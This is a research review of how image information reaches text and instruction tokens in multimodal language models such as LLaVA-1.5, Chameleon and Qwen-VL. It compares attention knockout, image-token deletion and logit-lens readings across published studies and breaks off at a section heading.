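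In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Yadav and colleagues argue that image information arrives in two stages. They used six types of GQA question, averaging 920 examples each, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. For each layer, they blocked attention in a window of nine layers around it and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. Their main results are for the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, and they report similar findings for LLaVA-1.5-7B and two later LLaVA models.

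Blocking the final position's attention to the image made little difference, but blocking its attention to the question's tokens in the middle layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to about 30%. For these questions, the final position therefore appears to get its image information mainly from the words of the question. This is the best evidence that instruction tokens carry the information, and not just the template tokens after them. It isn't conclusive, because attention was blocked in only nine layers at a time, and the final position could still attend to the image directly in the other 31.

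When Zhang and colleagues blocked the question tokens' access to the image, the probability dropped in two separate ranges of layers. It fell by about 60% on average when the window was centred on layers 0 to 4. A smaller drop around layer 10 averaged about 21% for four of the six question types and less for the other two.

Zhang and colleagues then divided the image patches into those showing the objects the question asks about and all the others. If the question were "What colour is the dog?" and the photo showed a dog on a beach, the dog patches would be relevant and the beach patches irrelevant. The irrelevant patches accounted for most of the early drop, and the relevant patches for most of the later one. They infer that the model first adds general information about the image to the question tokens, and then information about the specific objects the question asks about.

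Fan and colleagues think the early stage is an artifact of knockout. In their view, text tokens in the first layers have to put their attention somewhere, and the image tokens merely absorb it. To test this, they moved all the attention that a text token gave to the image onto a single, randomly chosen image token. This keeps the split between image and text the same but cuts off 575 of the 576 patches. If the early layers were collecting information from across the picture, the model should do about as badly as under ordinary knockout.

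These are the GQA scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scores 61.95 when left alone:

| Layers | Attention to the image blocked | Attention merged onto one image token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–7 | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| 9–15 | 51.73 | 49.42 |

In the early layers, merging the attention onto one image token recovers nearly all of the score lost to blocking. The choice of token made little difference, with four choices giving scores between 61.55 and 61.98. In the middle layers, merging doesn't help, so the model depends on the content of the patches, and of particular patches. Blocking the 10% that received the most attention in layers 9 to 15 lowered the score to 54.09, while blocking the 10% that received the least left it at 61.93.

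A weakness of the merging experiment is that the one remaining token still passes on its content, which might include information about the whole picture because patches exchange information inside CLIP. Fan and colleagues addressed this for layers 2 to 7, where system prompt tokens could absorb the attention instead of the image. With no attention to the image in those layers, the average over four benchmarks and two models fell only from 72.6 to 72.1. Layer 1 did need an image token to absorb attention, and without one the average dropped to 65.2.

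But some of the paper's own results are evidence against the claim that early layers transfer no content. A test on layers 1 to 7 left the GQA score at 61.5, but the score on MME's perception tasks fell from 1507.6 to 1411.2, and the score on a benchmark for reading text in images fell from 58.2 to 56.8. These losses are modest compared with those in the middle layers, where the MME score fell to 722.6, slightly below the 750 expected from random guessing, but they suggest that the early layers contribute something on some tasks.

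On balance, the later of Zhang and colleagues' two stages is well supported and the early one is doubtful. The early drop in probability is about what one would expect if blocking the image upset the distribution of attention. The difference between blocking relevant and irrelevant patches doesn't rule this out, because the irrelevant patches usually cover most of the picture, so blocking them displaces more attention. Around layer 10, however, blocking the smaller group of patches did more damage, which displaced attention doesn't easily explain. The size of the early drop also exaggerates its effect on answers, since a probability can fall by 60% while the right answer stays in first place. Fan and colleagues' blocks in the early layers lowered GQA accuracy by less than five points. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' early knockout with merged attention would test the early stage fairly directly.

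Results on InternVL2-76B also suggest that the model takes in image information mainly in the middle layers. Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention to the image outside layers 20 to 40 of 80. F1 stayed between 0.75 and 0.81, close to the maximum, even when the block applied to both the prompt's text and the generated tokens.

Wu and colleagues estimated how much information about the answer is present only in the image tokens and how much only in the question's tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image-only part peaks in the first two layers and then declines, while the question-only part climbs steeply from about layer 19 and makes up 82% of the total in the last layer. They interpret this as visual information turning into language. However, when they cut the question's tokens off from the image in LLaVA-1.6-7B, the question-only part grew by 9.5% for one type of question. They attribute this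 growth to the model compensating for the block. A simpler possibility is that much of the question-only information never came from the image, so their estimates add little evidence about how image information reaches the question's tokens.

### When is the transfer finished?

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*, deleted the image tokens partway through models to make them faster. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they removed all the image tokens for the last 16 of the 32 layers.

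| Input | Total MME score |
|---|---|
| Image in all layers | 1866.10 |
| Image in layers 1–16 only | 1872.43 |
| Blank white image in layers 1–16 only | 845.39 |
| No image | 970.89 |

The model did as well as before, so whatever it needed from the image for these questions had reached the text by about layer 16. The blank image shows that the content of the picture matters, not just the presence of image tokens. Without an image, the model does no better than coin flips, which would score about 1,050 because MME adds up the two percentages for each of 14 tasks. That score therefore doesn't support Lin and colleagues' interpretation that the model can answer some questions from text alone.

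They found much the same in two newer models. Deleting the image tokens at layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and at layer 16 of 32 in InternVL2-4B slightly raised both models' MME scores.

The layer 16 cutoff doesn't apply to every benchmark, however. MME has only yes-or-no questions, and GQA seems to require image tokens for more layers. When Fan and colleagues deleted the image tokens from layer 20 onwards in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the GQA score fell from 61.95 to 59.13. Deleting them from layer 26 onwards barely changed the score (61.91).

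Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, deleted the image tokens at different layers in models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families, and compared different kinds of output for the same pictures. Early deletion had fairly little effect on single-token answers but made captions much worse. Captions came close to those produced without deletion only when the image tokens were kept until the later layers.

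This fits the knockout results. The model needs the relevant fact at the final position only once for a one-token answer, but when writing a caption it keeps returning to the image for more details, because the prompt's text doesn't hold enough of them. Ghosh and colleagues saw a similar split within single responses when they had LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B write a summary, a caption, reasoning and a conclusion. Early deletion damaged the caption most and the summary least.

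Ghosh and colleagues' results conflict somewhat with those of Kaduri and colleagues, who found that InternVL2-76B could lose access to the image halfway through its layers with almost no effect on its descriptions. The different measures may explain part of the conflict. Kaduri and colleagues use F1, which counts objects, while Ghosh and colleagues compare the meaning and wording of entire captions. The models also differ in size.

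A model can depend on the image tokens in late layers without having to process them there. Ghosh and colleagues replaced the image tokens at a given layer with their versions from a much earlier layer, and the captions hardly changed. When they did the same to the text tokens, the output got steadily worse as the gap between the layers grew. The image tokens thus seem to act as a fairly stable store from which the text tokens copy relevant information.

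How much image information the text tokens carry also depends on training. Ghosh and colleagues deleted the image tokens early and fine-tuned the models to imitate the original model's outputs. Captions recovered most of their quality at most deletion depths, but exact answers to questions about charts recovered much less. Apparently, a model can learn to move more of the general content into its text tokens before the image tokens are deleted, but precise details are harder to move.

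### Interpreting the F1 of 0

Kaduri and colleagues' result of zero has at least three possible explanations. The most obvious is that the model can't describe an image unless its instruction tokens contain a description.

One possible explanation is that the block broke the model rather than just depriving it of information. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) saw such a collapse in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a later model in the LLaVA family. When they blocked all text tokens from the image, accuracy on the question set VQAv2 fell from 0.80 to 0.00. Many VQAv2 questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that only lacked the picture would get some right by chance. The score of zero suggests that the model had stopped answering normally.

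Fan and colleagues' work suggests a mechanism for such a breakdown, since text tokens in the first layer of LLaVA-1.5 need an image token to absorb their attention. But this can't be the whole explanation for InternVL2-76B. Blocking its early layers did little harm as long as layers 20 to 40 remained open, so the drop to zero must also depend on blocking those middle layers. In LLaVA-1.5's middle layers, merging failed to help and the content of the patches mattered. If InternVL2-76B is similar, the loss of information explains a large part of the drop.

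The other possibility is that the model apologizes because it chooses the first word of its answer without image information. The final position, which produces that word, was probably in the blocked group, and "I'm sorry" is a reasonable way to begin without information about an image. Later words can attend to the image, but they continue the apology, so F1 would be 0 even if the model could have described the image well after a different opening.

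If this is right, the zero shows only that the prompt's text must receive enough information for the model to start a description, perhaps little more than the fact that there is an image. An easy test would be to make the answer begin with "The image shows", or to block "describe the image" while leaving the final position open. Until someone runs either test, the 0.4 is more informative, because it shows that specific content from a photograph passes through the text tokens.

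### Models that pass the image through one token

In LLaVA-style models, information reaches the text tokens from many image tokens. Serra and colleagues found that in Chameleon and Emu3, much of the information about an image instead passes through a special token that marks the end of the image in the input. They call these models native multimodal models. Both were trained on text and images together from the start, rather than built on an existing language model, and can generate images as well as text.

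Serra and colleagues blocked the text tokens either from this end-of-image token or from all the other image tokens:

| Model and task | No block | End-of-image token blocked | All other image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions (VQAv2) | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions (COCO) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions (VQAv2) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions (COCO) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
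| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, questions (VQAv2) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, captions (COCO) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, losing the end-of-image token hurts performance more than losing all the other image tokens. Emu3 fits this pattern less well, because losing the other image tokens hurt its question answering more. In LLaVA-OneVision, the end-of-image token hardly matters.

Blocking might simply break the model, so they also did an experiment that adds information instead of removing it. They gave the model a photograph of one animal and the text "This animal is a", and replaced the hidden state of the end-of-image token with the one from a photograph of a different animal. At the layers where this worked best, Chameleon gave the other animal a higher probability than the one in the original photograph in about 90% of cases, and Emu3 in about 75%. The same replacement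 had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

The route from the image to the instruction tokens therefore depends on the model. In LLaVA-1.5, information about a dog can reach the token "describe" from the patches that show the dog. In Chameleon, most of that information would come from a single token that summarises the whole image. A knockout that blocked the patches but not that token would make the instruction tokens seem far less dependent on the image than they are.

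## Which words appear at the instruction tokens of LLaVA-1.5 and similar models?

The most direct test is to give LLaVA-1.5 a photograph, project the hidden state at "describe" onto the vocabulary after every layer, and print the top words. It is hard to find a paper that does this. Lai and colleagues come closest because they project every instruction token, but their score is the probability of an object name they already have. That score doesn't show which words rank highest at "describe", or whether someone could tell from those words what the photograph shows.

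Most other papers project different positions. Neo and colleagues read image tokens, and *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (2025) applies the logit lens while the model is generating its answer. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also read image tokens, but they give a good reason to look at the instruction tokens. Projecting the image tokens of Qwen2.5-VL often works badly, and they attribute this to image information spreading to the text tokens. If they are right, projecting the text tokens might reveal the missing words, but their method doesn't do this.

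Nearly all the published words therefore come from the final position or from attention heads that feed text tokens. The final position's lists are the best available substitute for lists at "describe", but not a very good one, because they lean towards the answer the model is about to give.

### Words for the task

Fan and colleagues print three sets of lists from the final position of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two are their evidence that early layers identify the task. One prompt is "How many cars are there in the image?", and these are the top five entries at some of the layers:

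| Layer | Top five entries |
|---|---|
| 9 | number, rita, multip, nim, arden |
| 10 | number, arden, rita, ubre, nim |
| 13 | number, three, count, number, four |
| 14 | four, number, three, Ges, two |
| 16 | four, three, number, two, five |
| 19 | four, three, five, several, six |

"Number", a word for the task, ranks first from layer 9 to layer 13. Some words further down the lists look like junk but are related to it, such as "licz", the start of the Polish word for "number", and "mehrere", German for "several". "Ges" could be the start of "gesamt", German for "total", but too many German words begin that way to be sure. "Arden" and "rita" have no evident connection to cars or counting.

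From layer 14 onwards, "four" ranks first. It may be an answer based on the image, since the timing fits the knockout results, which put the main transfer of image information in about layers 9 to 15. However, Fan and colleagues don't state how many cars the photograph shows. The list at layer 19 also still contains "three", "five", "six" and "seven", as one might expect from any "how many" question, even without a picture. Running the same prompt on a photograph of two cars would show whether "four" came from the image.

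The car lists are also weak evidence about early layers because they start at layer 9, which is roughly where Fan and colleagues say the model begins to use the image.

Their other prompt, "What kind of apple is this?", does cover earlier layers (6 to 9), but the evidence is a single entry. They report it as "type", while the printed lists have "typen", presumably a German or Dutch form. It ranks fourth at layer 7, second at layer 8 and third at layer 9. The entry "sterd" ranks first in all four layers, and the list for layer 6 includes the beginnings of three Polish month names. That list also contains "Wikispecies", which a reader looking for words related to apples could count as a match.

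Both sets include layer 9, so they can be roughly compared there. The two lists of ten have no entry in common. "Number" appears only in the car list and "typen" only in the apple list, so the projection at least doesn't produce these words for every input. But the photographs presumably differed as well as the questions, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The early layers may hold visual information even if no visual words appear there. *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) trained a linear classifier for each layer at LLaVA-1.5's final position, with prompts asking whether the image shows an animal. In layers 1 to 4, accuracy stayed fairly stable when the wording of the question changed, and the paper concludes that these layers mainly encode the image. That is close to the opposite of Fan and colleagues' account. Both could be partly right if the early visual information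 is in a form the unembedding matrix doesn't turn into words.

### What one attention head would pass on

Fan and colleagues also take one attention head's value vector at the final position, multiply it by that head's output matrix, and project the result onto the vocabulary. The resulting words reflect what the head would pass on to a token that attends to the final position, rather than everything in the hidden state.

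All the printed results come from head 31, in layers 11 to 14:

| Question | Clearest list | Another list from the same head |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the place of origin? | location, locations, map (layer 13) | thy, thee, thou (layer 12) |
| How many apples are there in the image? | counting, counts, numbers (layer 12) | 你 ("you"), your, you (layer 11) |
| What is the make of the car on the left? | brand, companies, company (layer 13) | loro, ihnen, your (layer 12) |

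"Brand" is a good result because the prompt uses "make" instead, but these words again describe the task. The apple question also gives "two", "deux" and "three" at layer 13, any of which could be a prediction of the answer.

The pronouns in the last column have nothing to do with the questions. They may reflect the chat format, since the assistant starts to address the user at the final position. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and Fan and colleagues don't explain why they chose head 31. A reader can't tell how many of the others produce anything as clear as "brand".

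### "Lux" and the start of an answer

Fan and colleagues' third set contains their only definite visual word. The photograph includes the text "Luxmi Jewellers", and the prompt is "What are all the scene text in the image?" The lists cover four layers from 25 to 32. The entries fall into four groups:

| Most plausible explanation | Entries |
|---|---|
| Word from the prompt | all, scene, Scene, the |
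| Visual word | Lux, lux |
| Opening of an answer | The, In, There, It, A |
| Fragment or punctuation | L, I, quotation marks |

Some entries are hard to classify. "All" could come from the prompt or begin an answer such as "All the text reads…", and "In" is ambiguous in the same way. "L" may be the first letter of "Luxmi", and the quotation marks may appear because the model is about to quote the sign. A reader without the photograph and the prompt might mistake "scene" for a visual word, but it only repeats a word from the question.

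At layer 25, "Lux" and "lux" rank first and second. In the last two layers, "The" ranks first and "Lux" is further down, which matches the model's answer: "The scene text is 'Luxmi Jewellers'." Fan and colleagues infer that the model has identified the visual content by layer 25 and then uses the remaining layers to fit it into a sentence.

"Lux" is much better evidence than a common word like "dog", because a language model is unlikely to produce it unless the image contains it. The word is also several tokens away from the start of the actual answer. That doesn't quite rule out ordinary next-word prediction, since the model could have answered with only the shop's name, which begins with "Lux".

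*VScan* (2025), a paper on making these models faster, also projects hidden states layer by layer and reports that next-word predictions have largely settled by the middle layers. But Fan and colleagues' lists still change a lot after layer 25. The prompts may explain the difference, because a question with a one-word answer doesn't require the model to switch from "Lux" to "The".

Zhang and colleagues track the probability of the correct answer through the layers instead of printing lists of words. They measure it at the final position of LLaVA-1.5-13B, with and without a capital letter. The lowercase form becomes more probable first, and the capitalised form overtakes it in later layers. This fits the "Lux" example, where the content of the answer also comes before its final wording. However, the model had answered all of these questions correctly, so the answer word was bound to reach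 the top eventually. The result shows when this happens, but not which other words the position might hold.

### The final position in a newer model

Huang and Wang read the same position in Qwen3-VL-8B with their version of the Jacobian lens at layer 32. They used 100 everyday questions with one-word answers and measured how often the correct answer appeared among the top 1, 5 or 10 entries. They gave the model the photograph, a blank image with a sentence naming the answer, both, or neither.

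The answer appeared more often when the model was given the photograph than when it was given no evidence, and usually more often still when it was given the sentence. Giving it both worked about as well as giving it the sentence alone. So a reader can't tell from such a list alone whether the word "grind" came from a picture of a skateboarder or from text that mentions grinding.

In the Canadian flag example, this position strongly favours answers over descriptions. The top ten words include many forms of "Canada", while "maple" ranks only 116th, although a maple leaf is the most distinctive thing in the picture. Someone who wants to know what the model has detected in an image would learn more from "maple" than from another form of "Canada".

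The hidden state can contain the concept despite the low rank. Huang and Wang also rebuilt the part of the state specific to Canada as a sum of word directions, and "maple" had one of the five largest weights in that sum. A top-ten list therefore leaves out some words that describe the hidden state well.

### Words on their way from the image

Another approach is to project the information that attention carries from the image into the text. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, did this for LLaVA, with questions such as "What is the color of the dog?" built from 1,000 COCO photographs of animals. If a head gives patch $p$ the attention weight $a_p$, the patch contributes

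$$c_p = a_p\,O V h_p$$

to the final position, where $V$ and $O$ are the head's value and output matrices. Projecting $c_p$ onto the vocabulary gives a list of words for this one contribution.

Yu and Ananiadou measured the results with the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the word's rank. A word that always came first would score 1, and one that always came second would score 0.5. For the 20 most important patches, the correct colour scored 0.719 and a random colour 0.017.

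The paper describes 0.719 as equivalent to a rank of 1.4, but the measure can hide bad failures. A colour that ranked first for seven photographs and 1,000th for three would score 0.70. High and low ranks also differ little in probability here. The log probability of the correct colour was only 0.09 higher than that of the random colour, which makes the correct colour about 9% more probable. A small gap is natural for a single patch with a small attention weight, and many such contributions can add up.

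The method also helps to produce its own result. Yu and Ananiadou chose the important heads and patches by how much they raised the log probability of the correct answer $b$:

$$S = \log p(b \mid h + o) - \log p(b \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the final position before the layer and $o$ is the contribution under test. A vector that makes "brown" more probable when added to the hidden state will usually rank "brown" highly on its own, as they note from earlier work. However, their method of choosing patches didn't guarantee where in the picture the patches would be. In 200 random examples they looked at, the most important patches were on the animal, which is better evidence that the colour came from the image.

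*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* asks LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in a photograph in one word. To find the heads that matter, it disables a random 75% of heads 10,000 times per photograph and fits a linear model that predicts the answer's score from which heads are still active. It then projects the outputs of the top five heads onto the vocabulary for three photographs, of a dog, a boat and a donut, and prints the resulting words.

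Some heads are in the top five for more than one photograph. Their first three words are:

| Head | Dog | Boat | Donut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, head 29 | NR, Nature, Safari | fish, boat, cru | 食 ("food"), jed, 料 ("material") |
| Layer 15, head 22 | dog, fetch, water | not in top five | Baker, bread, dess |
| Layer 17, head 18 | not in top five | boats, ships, vessels | ourd, oca, Bak |
| Layer 20, head 5 | dog, dogs, Dog | not in top five | Bak, dess, pas |

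This comparison comes closest in these readings to a proper image contrast, because only the photograph changes, while the prompt and the head stay the same. The words for head 5 in layer 20 change from ones about dogs to ones about baking, which is hard to explain by the projection or the model's language habits. The paper doesn't present the lists as a contrast, and three photographs are very few, but I trust this comparison more than any single list containing a word that matches the photograph.

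The heads' lists don't always include the object's name. None of the five donut lists contains "donut", possibly because the tokenizer splits it into pieces, but they do contain "cookie", "bread" and "pie". For the dog, one head's list includes "water" and "beach", which presumably describe the background, and another's begins with "oga", "heits" and "Ces". Head 29 of layer 14 has "Beaut" in its lists for both the dog and the donut, so that entry probably reflects the head more than either picture.

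The same paper found that these words do not end up at the question's tokens. When it blocked image information from reaching one text token at a time, the score of the answer barely changed for any token of the question. The label that opens the assistant's turn mattered far more. LLaVA-1.5-7B splits this label into five tokens, and letting only three of them receive image information preserved 97.7% of the score.

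This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the final position gets its image information mainly through the question's words. Differences between the prompts may explain the conflict. In "What colour is the dog?", the model can match "dog" with part of the image, but "What is the main object in the image?" has no such word. "Describe the image" is more like the second prompt, so if this explanation is right, its visual words might appear mostly in the template tokens after it. The blocking test also kept only the heads that the answer depended on most, so the question's tokens could still hold image information that this answer didn't need.

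### How far the readings agree

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the lists suggest a fairly consistent order. Words for the task appear around layers 7 to 13, and possible answers appear from about layer 13. The attention heads that carry recognisable image words are in layers 14 to 20, or 15 to 21 if the first layer counts as 1. A visual word ranks first in the final position's list at layer 25, and opening words such as "The" replace it by layer 31. But nobody has shown this whole sequence for one photograph and one prompt. The sequence combines results from several prompts, and its middle part comes from attention heads rather than hidden states.

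The number of examples varies greatly, and the readings that print the most words use the fewest photographs:

| Reading | Model | What it projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Hidden state at the final position | 3 prompts |
| Fan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | What one head would pass on | 3 prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Answer word at the final position | Questions answered correctly |
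| *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Outputs of the top five heads | 3 photographs |
| Yu and Ananiadou | LLaVA | Contributions of image patches | Questions from 1,000 photographs |
| Huang and Wang | Qwen3-VL-8B | Final position, with a Jacobian lens | 100 questions and 46 flags |

Fan and colleagues give no rule for choosing their prompts, which illustrate a claim. The three photographs in the attention-head study appear to come from a set of 200 that the model had identified correctly, and the heads were those with the most influence on the answer. Such examples can show that readable words sometimes occur, but not how often. They also leave out photographs that the model misidentifies, which may be the most useful case.

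## How do readings at instruction tokens differ from readings at image tokens?

Most researchers who apply the logit lens to multimodal models use it on image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, each image token stands for a known patch of the picture, so if a patch shows a dog's ear, we can check whether the words read from its token include "dog" or "ear". An instruction token such as "describe" has no patch, so the words read from it could reflect the picture, the rest of the prompt or the words the model expects next. According to *Process then Retrieve* (2026), image tokens already group by meaning when they enter the language model, while text tokens acquire their meaning gradually.

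### Information about an object sits near its patches

Neo and colleagues tested where LLaVA-1.5 holds information about an object. They used COCO photographs in which the object covered about 2 to 4% of the picture, and replaced some image tokens with an average image token before the language model processed them. They then checked whether the model still named the object in a description, answered "Yes" when asked if it was there, and correctly answered questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the share of originally correct responses that became wrong.

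| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own patches | 12.6 | 33.33% | 15.38% | 33.33% |
| The same plus adjacent patches | 33.4 | 71.79% | 51.28% | 86.67% |
| Patches ranked highest by a gradient method | 40 | 48.72% | 35.90% | 50.00% |
| Random patches | 40 | 2.44% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline drop of over 70% is the 71.79% for descriptions, which comes from replacing both the object's patches and the adjacent ones. Replacing only the object's patches causes a much smaller drop, probably because patches exchange information inside CLIP, so the surrounding patches also contain some information about the dog.

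Neo and colleagues kept only photographs in which the model failed to name the object once they had covered it with noise. This excludes photographs where the model could identify the object from the rest of the scene, but it also makes the drops larger than they would be for ordinary photographs. The sample may also be small. The filters left 4,318 photographs, but every LLaVA-1.5 figure for the first two tests, except the random baseline, is a multiple of 1/39, which suggests about 39 photographs. The effect also holds in LLaVA-Phi, a related model, where replacing the object and adjacent patches caused drops of 82.89% to 96.23%.

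A second experiment suggests that the final position gets some of its information from those patches indirectly. Neo and colleagues left the image tokens intact but blocked the final position from attending to the object and its adjacent patches in all layers. The model still got 67% of the open questions right, compared with about 13% when they replaced the same tokens. So in many cases the information passed through other image tokens or through text, such as the word "bed" in the question. The experiment doesn't separate these routes.

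### When image tokens become readable

The dog's patches contain the information from the start, but it becomes readable as words only after many layers. For LLaVA-1.5, the best layer was on average about three quarters of the way through the model, and even there the object's name ranked first at only 23.7% of the object's tokens. Neo and colleagues repeated this test on Qwen2-VL-2B with 253 photographs. The best layer was again late (25.1 of 29 on average), but the share was only 6.5%, so results from LLaVA-1.5 may overstate how well the method works. The test also counts only the object's name, so it excludes reasonable words such as "look" and "gaz" (presumably the start of "gaze"), which the projection gave for the face of a child in a go-kart.

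*Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* found a similar pattern in 2024 using photograph captions instead of object names. It measured recall, the share of a caption's words that appear among the words decoded from the image tokens. Recall rose through the middle layers to a peak of 0.39, then fell.

The paper tested InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 but doesn't say which produced this curve. *Investigating Multimodal Interaction in Vision Large Language Models* (Wei, 2025), a later thesis by the same first author, repeats the experiment with the 13-billion-parameter versions of both models, which have 40 layers. Its recall charts extend to 0.4 or 0.5 for InstructBLIP and 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5, so the peak of 0.39 probably comes from InstructBLIP.

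This matters because InstructBLIP's connector condenses each image into 32 tokens, none of which corresponds to a fixed patch, whereas LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens. Decoding that many tokens can yield many more caption words, but also many more wrong ones. In Wei's charts, the share of LLaVA's decoded words that match the caption never exceeds 0.08.

The late timing complicates the idea that "describe" simply copies a finished word from the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, knockout experiments place the main transfer of image content to text tokens at roughly layers 9 to 15, well before the image tokens are most readable. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* suggests that attention heads retrieve information that the image tokens have partly converted into text. If so, some of the conversion must happen in the heads or at the receiving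 token. A poor reading at the dog's patches in layer 12 therefore doesn't rule out a good one at "describe" a few layers later.

### Checking a word against its place in the picture

*Reading Images Like Texts* arranges the words decoded from image tokens in a grid, with one word for each patch, and calls this a token map. In an illustration with a bear, words such as "fur", "paw" and "bear" fill the cells where the animal is, surrounded by "rock" and "water". The study then gives each object a set of keywords (such as "head", "eye" and "nose" for the bear) and colours every cell whose word is in the set. If the coloured area has the shape of the bear, the projection probably isn't producing the words at random. A matching shape is much stronger evidence than finding "bear" somewhere in the lists, although a broad set of keywords can improve the match.

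Where a word appears can also show that it is misleading. In a photograph of apples, Neo and colleagues found number words at background tokens, possibly referring to the number of apples. When they replaced those tokens with average ones, the number words still appeared and the model's description didn't change. They conclude that such words may be an artefact of the language model's processing rather than information from the patches.

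The same check doesn't work for a number word at an instruction token, because there is no particular region of the image where the word should appear. A count taken from the picture would appear at the same token as a typical answer to "How many apples are there?", so the word's position can't distinguish them.

### Does visual content leave the image tokens?

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, who blame blurred maps of image tokens on visual content spreading to the text tokens, try to prevent this with an extra training objective, Logit Lens Loss. For a word $v$ such as "cat", it is

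$$L_{\text{LLL}} = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} -\log p(v \mid h_s) + \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{s \notin P'} -\log\bigl(1 - p(v \mid h_s)\bigr)$$

where $P$ is the set of all image tokens, $P'$ contains those inside a box around the cat, and $h_s$ is the last-layer hidden state of token $s$. The first term rewards a high probability of "cat" inside the box, and the second penalises it outside. They add half of this loss to the usual next-word loss.

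The extra loss improved the maps. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki scored them by turning each map into a mask and measuring its overlap with the true region of an object described in words. On the RefCOCO benchmark, the overlap for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 59.4% before fine-tuning, 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.8% with the extra loss. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 63.2%, 65.1% and 71.2%. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE rose from 86.23% to 90.03% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 92.40% with the extra loss, while performance on general question answering barely changed.

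These results show that training can make image tokens more readable, but not that spreading made them hard to read. Attention copies information without deleting it from the source, so the token "describe" can receive information about the cat while the cat's patches keep all of it. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also put the image before the text, so the causal mask keeps text information from reaching the image tokens.

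A simpler explanation is that ordinary training doesn't push image tokens to be readable in the last layer. No later layer attends to their last-layer states, and the model doesn't use those states to predict a word, so they have no effect on the next-word loss. The new objective trains image tokens to be readable, and it also supplies boxes showing where the objects are, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

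The last-layer state of "describe" has no effect on the answer either, but Vicuna's earlier training on text did train it to predict the next word at such positions. An unreadable image token may therefore give junk, while an instruction token is more likely to give a sensible continuation of the prompt, which is arguably more misleading because it looks like a meaningful reading.

### What prompt order changes

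When the image comes first, the causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to the question. Wei compared four prompts: a request for a caption, a question, random words and no text at all. For LLaVA-1.5, the curves for words decoded from the image tokens nearly overlapped, as expected. For InstructBLIP they differed. The empty prompt gave the best readings between about layers 13 and 30, but in later layers it and the random words did much worse than normal instructions. Wei speculates that the model associates more freely without a prompt. InstructBLIP's connector also receives the instruction while it extracts the image features, which would explain how a question can influence earlier image tokens.

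In most other models, a question can change the image tokens only if it comes before the image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, studied this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, mostly with simple pictures of coloured shapes. They trained a linear classifier for each layer to tell, from an object's image tokens, whether the preceding question was about that object. For questions such as "What shapes are above the green square?", accuracy started near 50% (chance) and peaked in the middle to late layers. It stayed at chance when there was no text before the image, and when the text described shapes, whether or not they were in the picture. So mentioning an object isn't enough to cause the change, which depends on what the question asks for.

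The model also uses this marking. Song and colleagues averaged the difference between an object's tokens when the question was about that object and when it wasn't, then added the average to another object's tokens. In one example, the question was "How many green shapes are there?", and adding this vector to a blue cross's tokens changed the answer to 2. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this worked about 60% of the time for counting questions and nearly always for yes-or-no and spatial questions.

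In later layers, the prompt also strengthened particular attributes in the image tokens. A prompt to focus on shape or colour mainly strengthened the component for that attribute. When a prompt asked about the front object in an overlapping pair, the components for that object's shape and colour grew even though the prompt named neither. Components for shapes and colours missing from the picture hardly changed.

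This suggests that the question amplifies what is in the picture and doesn't add to it. But none of these prompts named a shape or colour that was missing from the picture, so the experiment can't show whether "Is there a cat?" would add "cat" to the patches that show a dog. Song and colleagues also measured these components with directions calculated from other image tokens rather than with vocabulary words, so it isn't clear how much the projected lists would change.

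Leaving aside the system prompt, the order determines what each reading can reflect:

| Order | Image tokens | Instruction tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question | Image only | Image and question |
| Question, image | Image and question | Question only |
| Question, image, question | Image and question | First copy: question only. Second copy: image and question |

Abhinandan and colleagues tested the third order, with the question both before and after the image, in Qwen3-VL-8B. The image tokens were the same as when the question came only before the image (cosine similarity 1.000), so any benefit from repeating the question must come from how later tokens use the image.

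The repeated question could also serve as a check on instruction tokens. The first "describe" has no access to the image and the second does, so a word that ranks highly at both probably reflects a general tendency of the model or an effect of the prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the second copy also has access to the first and is at a different position in the sequence. This check doesn't replace running the same prompt with a different image.

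### How much clarity comes from a restricted vocabulary?

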